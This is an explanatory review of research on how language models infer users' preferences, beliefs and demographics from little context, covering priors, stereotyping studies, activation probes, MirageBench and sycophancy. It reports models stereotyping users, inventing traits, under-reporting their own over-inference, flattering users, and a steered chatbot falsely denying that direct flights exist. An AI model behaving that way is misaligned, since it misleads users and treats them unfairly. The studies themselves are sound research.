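# How language models attribute preferences to users they know little about

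## What does it mean for a language model to attribute a preference to a user?

A language model attributes a preference to a user when it treats the user as wanting or believing something, whether or not the user mentioned it. A request for a dinner idea or a bug fix leaves out nearly everything about the person who made it, so the model has to make assumptions to give a useful reply. People face the same problem with strangers, and psychologists call the ordinary ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "mindreading." Research on how language models do this is much newer, and its central question is where a model's guess comes from when the user has provided almost no information.

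### Chat models and what reaches them

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. At this stage the network will continue any text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations and adjust it further using people's judgments of which answers are better. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, describe the result as behavioural tendencies similar to preferences. Developers deliberately reward some of these tendencies, such as caution and politeness, while others come from the original text without anyone intending them. Some companies also have the model do part of the judging. Anthropic, for example, has its model Claude criticise and revise its own answers against written principles (Fortune, 2026).

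The user interacts with the assistant persona, the character that a trained chat model presents when it answers as itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, distinguishes this character from the underlying model. A language model can continue any input, but OpenAI has tuned its chat models to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

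All the information such a model has about a user arrives in a list of messages. The company may add some, the developer of the app adds others, the user types the rest, and tools such as a web search add their results. The list may not keep everything the user typed. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not be aware of this. When a developer calls the model directly from a program, the assistant cannot determine whether a separate end user exists.

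Some products add a memory. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, calls the stored history a "front-loaded prior" over the user, made up of identifiers, demographic attributes and records of earlier exchanges. Even with a memory, a system does a lot of guessing, because users' explicit statements about what they want are, as the survey describes them, informative but typically sparse.

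### Attributions, spoken and silent

A model attributes a preference explicitly when it puts the preference into words, for example because someone asked what the user wants, and implicitly when its answer makes sense only if the user has that preference. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf and doesn't mention layovers. In the reply that OpenAI approves of, the assistant says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights and invites corrections. If it had searched for non-stop flights without comment, it would have attributed the same preference implicitly, and the user would have had no chance to object.

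Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a description of the character the company wants its model to have, includes a name for a large class of silent cases: "background desiderata", standards that a reply should meet although the user might never think to list them. A programmer who asks for a fix presumably does not want the code back in a different language. (Xu and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" for something else, namely whether the user has stated a preference or the system has inferred it.)

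A user's preferences (what they want) are also distinct from their beliefs (what they think is true), and a model can be right about either and wrong about the other. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user asks only whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI counts a flat "no" as a mistake, partly because the user may be a parent with a child beside them. The hedged reply it recommends protects a belief that someone in the room might hold, but that person may not want to keep the belief, and a doubtful eight-year-old may well want the truth.

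A context is sparse when the conversation, however long, contains little or no evidence about the preference or belief in question. Forty pages of messages about a tax return are still a sparse context for a question about dinner. A default is what a model attributes to a user when the context does not settle the matter. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a set of three studies of financial questions with something essential left out, describes defaults in nearly the same way: "defaults fill what the context leaves open". In one of its manipulations, swapping the order of the columns in the data changed which plan came out in front in 61 of 84 pairs. An apparent assumption about the user can therefore be an effect of which column comes first.

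### Whose prior?

Bayes' rule makes the role of the default exact. Write θ for a preference and c for the context:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ)

In the formula P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) P(θ), the left side is the probability that the user has the preference, given the conversation. The likelihood, P(c | θ), is how probable this conversation would be if the user had that preference. The prior, P(θ), is how probable the preference was before the user typed anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the likelihood is multiplied by the prior for every possible preference, and the results are scaled to add up to one.

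In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a dinner suggestion and adds nothing else. In the population that users come from, 10 per cent of people prefer vegetarian food. When asked to choose a dinner for itself, the model picks a vegetarian one 90 per cent of the time.

Vegetarians and other people ask for dinner suggestions in much the same words, so the wording is about equally likely from either group, and the estimate of what the user wants depends only on the prior. The conversation contains no evidence about which prior to use. The user's chance of wanting vegetarian food is 10 per cent if the prior is the base rate, meaning the share of the population with the preference, but 90 per cent if it is the model's own pattern of choice.

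Evidence shrinks the gap, though slowly at first. Suppose the user mentions a cupboard full of lentils, and a vegetarian is three times as likely as anyone else to do so. The 10 per cent estimate rises to 25, and the 90 per cent estimate to 96. If the user then writes a sentence that a vegetarian is a thousand times as likely as anyone else to write, both estimates end up above 99 per cent and the starting figure hardly matters. Silence can also count as evidence. If four in ten vegetarians would have mentioned their diet in the request, and this user did not, the base-rate estimate falls from 10 per cent to a little over 6.

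The formula is a tool for the observer, who can use it without assuming that the network carries out this calculation. It shows that when the context contains little information about the user, a model acts as if it had some prior, so we need to find out whose prior it is.

### Five candidate defaults

A model that knows little about a user may attribute its own dispositions to them, meaning the choices and opinions it gives when asked, or made to choose, for itself. Attributing a preference to someone because one has it oneself is called projection. In people, it is a leading explanation of the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice estimate it to be more common than people who make the opposite choice do. Projection is easy to understand under simulation theory, which holds that people read other minds by running their own decision processes on pretended inputs. Theory-theory,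 which holds that people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, fits better with defaults that come from other sources. Direct evidence that language models project onto their users is limited.

A model has processed an enormous amount of text about what people eat, so it could instead use the base rate and treat the user as a random member of the population. Or it could use a stereotype, guessing from a name or a turn of phrase, for example, that the user belongs to a group, and attributing a preference on that basis. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid one version of this, which is making unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. Unless something suggests otherwise, Claude should treat the user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public.

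A general assumption about what people want is the default that OpenAI has written down. The October 2025 version of its document tells the assistant to assume goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", along with a weak preference for kindness, the pursuit of truth and a few other goods. This is close to the base rate without being the same thing. A population has a spread of tastes, 10 per cent one way and 90 the other. An average person has a single taste, and in the invented population that person eats meat. (OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document.)

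Finally, the model can abstain or ask the user instead of guessing. Anthropic tells Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, and OpenAI wants its models to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" but not trivial ones.

| Default | Attribution after the bare request | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Own dispositions | 90 per cent chance of wanting vegetarian food | A vegetarian dish, nine times in ten or always |
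| Base rate | 10 per cent chance | A vegetarian dish one time in ten, or never |
| Stereotype | The supposed group's rate; no prediction without a cue | Varies with the user's name, spelling or language |
| General assumption | Wants something tasty, easy and affordable | A familiar dish, probably with meat |
| Abstaining or asking | None | A question about diet, or one dish of each kind |

The last column has double entries because the same attribution can lead to different actions. A model that puts the chance of a vegetarian user at 10 per cent might suggest vegetarian dishes 10 per cent of the time, never (because each user is more likely to eat meat), or always. Suppose a vegetarian gets a value of 1 from a vegetarian dish and 0 from a meat dish, while everyone else gets 1 from meat and 0.95 from a good lentil curry. The meat dish is then worth 0.90 on average (0.9 × 1) and the curry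 0.955 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95), so a model with exactly the right base rate does best by always suggesting the curry. OpenAI explicitly wants replies of this sort, which it calls "a robust answer or a safe guess", when a user's intent is unclear.

A user who happens to be vegetarian and is delighted with a curry recipe has learned almost nothing about the model. Projection would have produced the curry, but so would caution, a stereotype that happened to be right, or one in ten draws from the base rate. The invented numbers also make projection and the base rate easier to tell apart than they often are, because they set the model's taste at 90 and the population's at 10. Models learn from human text, so on many questions their choice will match the majority's, and projection and the base rate will then predict the same reply.

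Models seem to be bad at asking users about a preference instead of guessing it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models answer "can't decide" when a list of someone's preferences doesn't settle a comparison between bundles of goods. The two models in this test gave that answer at or near zero per cent of the time. They got every matched comparison that did have an answer right, so they could compare bundles, but they also chose an answer when the list didn't support one. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) has models follow building instructions from two speakers, one less reliable than the other. It reports that some models lowered their confidence for the less reliable speaker, but that this uncertainty did not reliably lead them to seek information effectively.

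A deeper problem with asking is that the user may not have an answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) simulates shoppers who form some of their preferences during the conversation. The five models in the study recommended well when they were given the full set of preferences at the start. None did as well when they had to learn the preferences through conversation, and all did worse when some of the preferences were of a kind that a plain question cannot retrieve. In the formula, θ may have no fixed value when the user sends the first message.

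### What "the model's own dispositions" can mean

The claim that a language model picks vegetarian dinners 90 per cent of the time needs explaining, because a model does not eat. Researchers have measured dispositions in several ways, and the results do not agree closely enough for one measure to replace another.

One way to measure a model's own preferences is to make it act on its choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start on the one it picked. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer the asker would not like, and they agreed surprisingly closely about which kinds of question to take. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). This is probably the best evidence that there is something stable to measure. But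 these preferences are about which task to do. To test whether a model projects its preferences onto users, a researcher needs the model's own choice between the same options the user has, such as two dinners.

Forced choices also reflect much besides preference. Wang and colleagues found that several models were strongly biased towards one position in the pair, and had to estimate and remove that bias. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between a sooner reward and a later one, listing the options in both orders. For delays of one to five years, several model families changed their answer with the order more often than they kept it, which means they were responding to the layout of the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to answer probabilities, where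 a model with no preference and no bias should put half on each label. It also treats the conditions for calling these probabilities stable preferences as things to test, since the architecture does not guarantee them.

A forced choice also leaves out the option of having no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and then to choose between them in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract comparisons. Allowing these answers only in the abstract comparisons raised the match between the two rankings of values for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought the match to zero or below for many models,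 because so few real choices remained. The 90 per cent in the dinner example might also disappear if the model could answer "no preference", which would leave it with no preference to project.

Asking a model for its opinions is easier and looks tidier than examining its replies to users, but the two methods can give different results. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models standard questionnaires on values and personality. They then measured how probable each model found various replies to 104 real queries. Earlier work with human raters had linked these replies to the same values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaire scores and reply probabilities were only 0.11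 to 0.31. In people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, which suggests that the mismatch in models isn't simply due to the two instruments measuring different things. Part of the problem is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they are measuring. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models' answers became less consistent.

That result should temper the boldest claim in this area, which is that models do have values, and that these "swing" from one answer to the next yet stay "rigid" around a narrow core. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, having put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people. Most models differed more from their nearest country than any two countries differed from each other. If that holds up, it would help researchers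 tell projection from base rates, because the two would often make different predictions. But the comparison rests on survey-style answers, which Song and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behaviour. The paper's opening demonstration of swing and rigidity also uses a task with a right answer, predicting which emoji belongs to a tweet, and giving the same wrong answer five times does not obviously show that a model holds a value.

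It remains unclear whose dispositions these are. Training has rewarded the assistant persona for agreeable answers, but the network under it can also write characters who want quite different things. The persona selection model is a hypothesis that later training picks one of these many characters, which would make the assistant's tastes one set among many. Cook and colleagues show that framing can change a model's choices considerably. Most of the models they asked to divide a sum of money with another party split it almost evenly. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from the first person to the third also changed their behaviour. This last effect complicates any test of projection, because the obvious design asks a model what it would choose and then what the user would choose, and the change of person could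 by itself change the answer.

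## What do models infer about a user from a few words?

When a user says miso soup is their favourite food and asks what else to try, a model may infer their race, age and income from this and suggest dishes to match, even though the user mentioned none of these traits. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for cases where a model changes its answer because of user traits it has inferred but not been told. Stereotyping from a cue, as in the soup example, is one form of it.

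A stereotype takes two steps, from the cue to a group and from the group to a preference, and a sum over groups keeps them apart. With g for a group, and θ and c for the preference and the context as before:

P(θ | c) = Σ_g P(θ | g, c) × P(g | c)

The last term is the probability that the user belongs to the group, given what they typed. The term before it is the probability that a member of the group who typed those words has the preference. Suppose 40 per cent of a group and 10 per cent of everyone else are vegetarian. If a user's first name implies a 50 per cent chance that they belong to the group, they have a 25 per cent chance of being vegetarian. If the name implies only a 10 per cent chance of membership, they have a 13 per cent chance of being vegetarian, hardly above the rate for people outside the group. Even an accurate stereotype supports only a weak attribution when the cue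 is weak, so a model that treats the name as conclusive is making a mistake.

A model could also go from the user's words to a reply without inferring what group the user belongs to. Text about miso soup tends to mention other Japanese dishes, whoever wrote it, so a model that has learned which words go together might suggest ramen to anyone who mentions miso soup. That reply looks the same as one based on a guess about the user's background, and researchers have had trouble telling the two apart.

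### Users who give no cues

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no information about the asker, such as how to improve a credit score. They told the models to infer the asker's gender, race, economic status, location and education. The only answer the evidence supports is "unknown". But in one example, a model attributed a question about preparing for a cruise to a White, urban, educated woman with a high income, on the grounds that such people take more cruises and that women plan ahead.

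Across all the questions, the models that guessed mostly described a White, educated, well-off city dweller, and more often a man than a woman. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not reliably guess less often.

These answers may be more lopsided than the models' underlying estimates, because a model that has to name one group will be right most often if it always names the likelier one. Most people in the United States are White and live in or near cities, so base rates could account for those two guesses. They account less easily for the male default, since men are only about half the population. Panda and colleagues noticed that models often left a male guess unexplained or called it statistically common, but justified a female one by mentioning care, empathy or planning.

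Panda and colleagues found that the guesses about gender and race almost disappeared when the prompt encouraged abstaining. To test whether models act on such guesses without being asked to guess, they compared three models' ordinary answers with answers written for a male and for a female user. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the one for the gender that the model had guessed. On questions where the guess was male, the ordinary answer's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female version for GPT-4.1 Mini, and 0.89 and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panda and colleagues take this as evidence of silent personalization, but the difference could also come from how models respond when told the user's gender. A model told that a woman is asking about cybersecurity may add a remark about women in technology, which moves that answer away from the ordinary one even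 if the model had never assumed a man.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) had models label the user as "Black", "White" or "Unknown". When a question contained no demographic cue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 chose "Unknown". Defaulting to White is therefore common but not universal, although a model that answers "Unknown" might still act as if the user belonged to a particular group.

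### Names, dialect and chat history

The main experiment by Tonneau and colleagues uses 14.8 million prompts to compare ways of signaling the same demographic group. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone is breaking the law. They then add a cue about the simulated user, which may be a first name in a memory note ("User name is Tyrone"), a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation by a real user, or a plain label such as "User is a Black male".

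In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, adding a user's name changed the answers in nearly the same way whether the name was typically Black or typically White. For each question, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one given without any cue, then correlated the shifts. The correlation was about 0.99 among three lists of names with little overlap, and also about 0.99 between typically Black and typically White names. Average outcomes for the two groups were close to equal. These were yes-or-no and salary questions that a name should not affect, and results may differ for matters of taste. Earlier work that Neplenbroek and colleagues review found that models gave more stereotyped replies to names associated with some cultures than to others.

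The kind of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signalled. Shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 on average under the same kind of cue, while shifts for the same group under different kinds correlated at about 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, which race got the more favourable answers depended on the cue, so an audit that used only one cue could have found either race favoured.

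The models also failed to infer the user's group from most of the cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models for the user's race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99 per cent of the users labelled as Black, but only 9 to 36 per cent of those with typically Black names (depending on the list), 10 per cent of those writing in dialect and under 2 per cent of those with a real chat history. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. This is good evidence that a model can respond to the form of the words without inferring the group of the person who wrote them.

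In other cases, answers did differ by inferred group. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White, after the researchers controlled for the question, its reading level and the race the cue was supposed to suggest. That intended race made no significant difference. This is a correlation, and the model guessed the user's race in a separate prompt, so the result does not establish that the guess caused the difference.

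### Reading a user from the activations

Asking a model who it thinks the user is may prompt a guess it would not otherwise have made, or a refusal that hides one. Researchers have therefore looked for these guesses inside the network. The best-known attempt, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model that is now several generations old.

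Their tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. Training one takes conversations whose users have known traits. Chen and colleagues could not find suitable ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, with instructions such as to make the conversation reflect that the user is male. After the user's last message they added the start of a sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its final token. A probe then learned one weight for each activation:

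p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations and θ, which stood for a preference in the earlier formulas, is the list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Each probe separated one category, such as older adults, from the others. The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested it on the rest, without changing the language model. At the best layer, the probes were right 98 per cent of the time about age, 94 per cent about gender, 96 per cent about education and 97 per cent about socioeconomic status.

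Chen and colleagues concluded that the model has an internal "user model", and built a dashboard that displays it during a chat. They also tried to change it by training another set of probes on activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence, and pushing the activations in the direction those probes had learned. In 93 to 100 per cent of cases, GPT-4 could then tell which of two answers the model had written for, say, an older adult and which for an adolescent. In one chat, the chatbot first offered direct flights to Hawaii, then claimed there were none after the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status.

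*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) has since weakened the argument based on probe accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on short runs of text from the same conversations, using nothing from inside the model. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, and the accuracy of every probe trained with the added sentence fell within the classifier's margin of error. Using only the user's messages gave equally high scores.

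Garg's general point is that a probe score means little without a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the wording alone is enough to score 96 per cent, a probe can score at most four points higher, which leaves little room to detect anything the model has inferred beyond the wording.

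This does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacked a user model. The probe would also have been about 98 per cent accurate if the model did represent its user's age, because the conversations were written to make the age apparent. Garg notes that such conversations can neither establish an internal user model nor rule one out. A test would be more informative if the wording changed between training and testing. Garg's text classifier dropped to between 76 and 90 per cent accuracy when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, so a probe could outperform it by a wider margin. Probes for whether a statement is true have passed a similar test. They reached 97 per cent accuracy when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier did no better than chance.

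The steering result is separate evidence, which Garg does not test. Researchers can push the model's activations along a direction that makes its answers suit older or poorer people, but this does not establish whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

### Remarks that point to a group

*Reading Between the Prompts* avoids part of this problem by separating what the user states from what the user's remarks suggest. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduces themselves, with or without a demographic detail ("I am a 16-year-old"), and then chats for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character. Some conversations include neutral items such as bread, while others include things that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as miso soup, beer or trips to the mall.

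They trained their probes only on the introductions, and included a "no information" class for those that stated no trait. Without that class, a probe would have to place every user in some group. The training data never paired foods such as miso soup with a label, so if a probe outputs "Asian" after a chat about Asian food, the model's activations must already link the two.

After introductions without any detail, the probes read "no information". During neutral chat, this reading stayed stable for OLMo 2 7B and largely stable for Llama 3.1 8B, although the age readings for Llama and Gemma 2 9B drifted towards "child". Stereotyped remarks changed the readings. For Gemma, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, against 7.4 per cent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

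The models rarely state these inferences. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2 per cent of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. It inferred a group from the user's remark and attributed tastes to the user based on that group, though the request practically demanded a guess.

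Stating an identity helped but did not always override stereotypes. When users named one group and then talked about things associated with another, the probes usually still identified the stated group. But for Gemma, with non-binary users, White users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe identified the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of cases and the stated one in only 24 to 39 per cent. For Llama, the probe identified the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the wrong gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

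Pushing the activations towards the stated group corrected most of this. For users who had stated nothing, pushing the activations towards "no information" did not correct the problem, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. These probes therefore offer no simple way to make a model agnostic about its user. The readings also have the same weakness as those from 2024, because they are taken just after the inserted words "I think the race of this user is", which encourage the inference that the researchers want to detect.

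### Conversations that real users wrote

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied conversations by real users who had reported their own traits. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, and 26,521 from another collection. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer the traits of the PRISM users.

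Always guessing the most common group, without using the conversation, gets a respectable score, called the majority baseline. Kimi beat this baseline on only two of seven attributes.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
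| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers when there is one guess per user. On education, Kimi did no better than random guessing. It named common groups such as men, young adults and native speakers too often, much like the models that had to guess from neutral questions. Probes on two smaller models usually beat the baselines, but their scores were low and far below those from 2024. Conversations written to reveal a trait are evidently a poor guide to what a model can infer from ordinary ones.

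A user's group also made little difference to the advice the models gave. The researchers added questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics to each conversation and had three models answer them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342, while the gap between two individual conversations could reach $20,000. In the other areas, the two groups that differed most got different answers to at most two questions in 50.

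The topic of the conversation best predicted the advice. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries to users who had been chatting about luxury travel and lower ones to users who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search. Topics still carry some demographic information. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower figures. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic traits fell by about 15 per cent.

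The sum over groups poorly describes what the models do here. A model that infers from a user's mention of "luxury hotels" that they expect a high salary is relying on that user's own words, and it may do so without inferring their age or race. Some of these attributions are reasonable guesses, but others are hard to defend. For example, given the same symptoms, models were more likely to advise users to see a doctor if those users had talked about their pets.

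### Traits that models invent

When a model has to write something personal about a user, it attributes far more to them than any cue supports. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this in August in *The Personalization Mirage*, using a benchmark called MirageBench. The benchmark gives a model three facts about each of 150 invented users, usually a job and a hobby or two. The model then writes a dating profile or a letter of recommendation, picks a birthday gift, plans a weekend, describes the user's flat, or says what stresses them most.

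Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, splits each reply into separate claims about the user and sorts them into four types. A grounded claim repeats one of the facts, and a reasonable one goes one common-sense step further. A stereotyped claim relies on what people expect of a group or occupation, and a fabricated one has no basis. Sun and colleagues count the last two types as "over-inference". A human who labelled 400 claims without seeing the model's labels agreed with it 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

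All 12 models made such claims, at rates from 35 to 49 per cent. The table below gives percentages of each model's claims, and the last column gives the total when the model audits its own reply.

| Model | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Total | Own audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
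| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

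These rates include claims that happen to be true of the invented user and claims that the task requires, so they are not error rates. A model cannot describe a stranger's flat from three facts without inventing details, and that task has the highest rate, at 58 per cent. Choosing a gift has the lowest, at 27 per cent. Letters of recommendation usually list achievements, so a model that invents one, such as "she mentored junior colleagues", may be following the genre without attributing anything to the user. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the claims.

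Sun and colleagues argue that developers should have an outside judge check such claims instead of relying on a model's own report. Models that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, this correlation is uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two most lenient auditors, shrinks it to about −0.33. The advice doesn't depend on a negative correlation, because models differ in how strictly they apply the labels, and a low figure from a model's own audit may only mean that it is lenient. A model's audit is more useful for comparing its own replies with one another, where it picks out the worse half moderately well. The outside judge also has limits. It is a single model from the same company as one of the models with the lowest rates, and only one person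 checked it.

Real users can say whether a guess about them is true, which MirageBench does not try to measure. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The users rated 77 per cent as accurate. About a tenth were both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. In one of these, the model mistook a detail in a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the user, and in another it treated a single request as a habit. The good score doesn't carry over to sparse contexts, because months of chats contain much more information than three facts and because people easily agree with vague descriptions of themselves.

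In MirageBench, fabricated claims outnumber stereotyped ones by about three to one (31 per cent against 10.5), so stereotypes drawn from cues account for only a small part of what models add about a user they hardly know. The source of the rest has not been identified. One of the flats had "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants", which could be the average flat in the training text, a convention of such descriptions, or the flat the model would choose for itself. Sun and colleagues did not ask the models for their own choices, so they would have counted a projected taste as a fabrication like any other.

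## What do models assume about a user's aims and reasoning?

Models can guess at a user's feelings and aims without any hint of the user's age, race or gender. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at a supermarket may want a verdict or reassurance that it was no big deal, and a model has to reply without knowing which. When researchers had GPT-4o describe the person behind this question, it gave a probability of 0.5 to someone annoyed by the signs and 0.3 to someone who suspects they are in the wrong and wants reassurance.

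Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, collected thousands of such descriptions to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to affirm users and agree with them too readily. They hypothesized that models misjudge what users want, and in particular underestimate how often users want information rather than reassurance.

### Reassurance or information?

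Three of the six sets of prompts concern personal troubles: requests for advice, messages about conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the Reddit posters in the set had behaved badly. The other three sets are trivia questions, patients' questions that contain a false belief about cancer, and a general sample of conversations with ChatGPT.

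In the open-ended version of the test, a model lists three possible descriptions of the user, with a probability for each, and then writes its reply. Six models could do this reliably: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two each from the Llama and Qwen families. On the personal prompts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. It appeared in 12 to 16 per cent of answers, and in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about the Reddit posts, so most answers did not contain it. The comparison with general prompts is better evidence, because the word "validation" appeared in about 26 per cent of the descriptions for personal prompts and 2 per cent of those for general ones.

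In the structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine traits. Five come from a psychological classification of the support people seek, such as emotional support or practical help. Cheng and colleagues added the other four: whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model does. The table gives average scores for four of the nine.

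| Prompts | Validation | Emotional support | Information and guidance | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Requests for personal advice | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Conflicts with other people | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Questions about cancer | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Trivia | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| General use | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

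The models rated the Reddit posters about equally high for wanting validation and for wanting information, which supports only half of the hypothesis. Models do attribute a wish for reassurance to people with personal troubles, but they don't seem to overlook the wish for information. Models can also infer a wish for validation from a few words. When the user followed a trivia question with "I think it's" and the right answer, the validation score rose from 0.16 to 0.57.

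Cheng and colleagues checked the attributions by showing people 90 of the prompts, each with a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely descriptions, and asking them to pick the best. Raters chose the first more than 40 per cent of the time for every model, against 33 per cent by chance, though the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. Other raters scored the nine traits themselves. They agreed well with the three best models about who wanted emotional support, but much less well about who wanted objectivity. The people who wrote the prompts took no part in the check, so the raters were guessing too. The check therefore shows that models guess roughly as an outside reader would, but not whether those guesses are correct.

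### Does the assumption cause the flattery?

Cheng and colleagues found that models were sometimes more sycophantic when they had to write down the scores before replying. Stating an assumption therefore seems to influence the reply, but the question itself may have prompted the assumption, as with guesses about a user's race or gender.

To get closer to a cause, the researchers trained linear probes on two Llama models, each to predict the score that a prompt received for one trait from the model's activations, averaged over the prompt. To steer the model, they added a multiple of a probe's weights, v, to the activations, h, while it wrote its reply:

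h_steered = h + α × v

A positive α should strengthen the assumption, and a negative α should weaken it. Another model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, indirectness (suggesting instead of telling), and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem.

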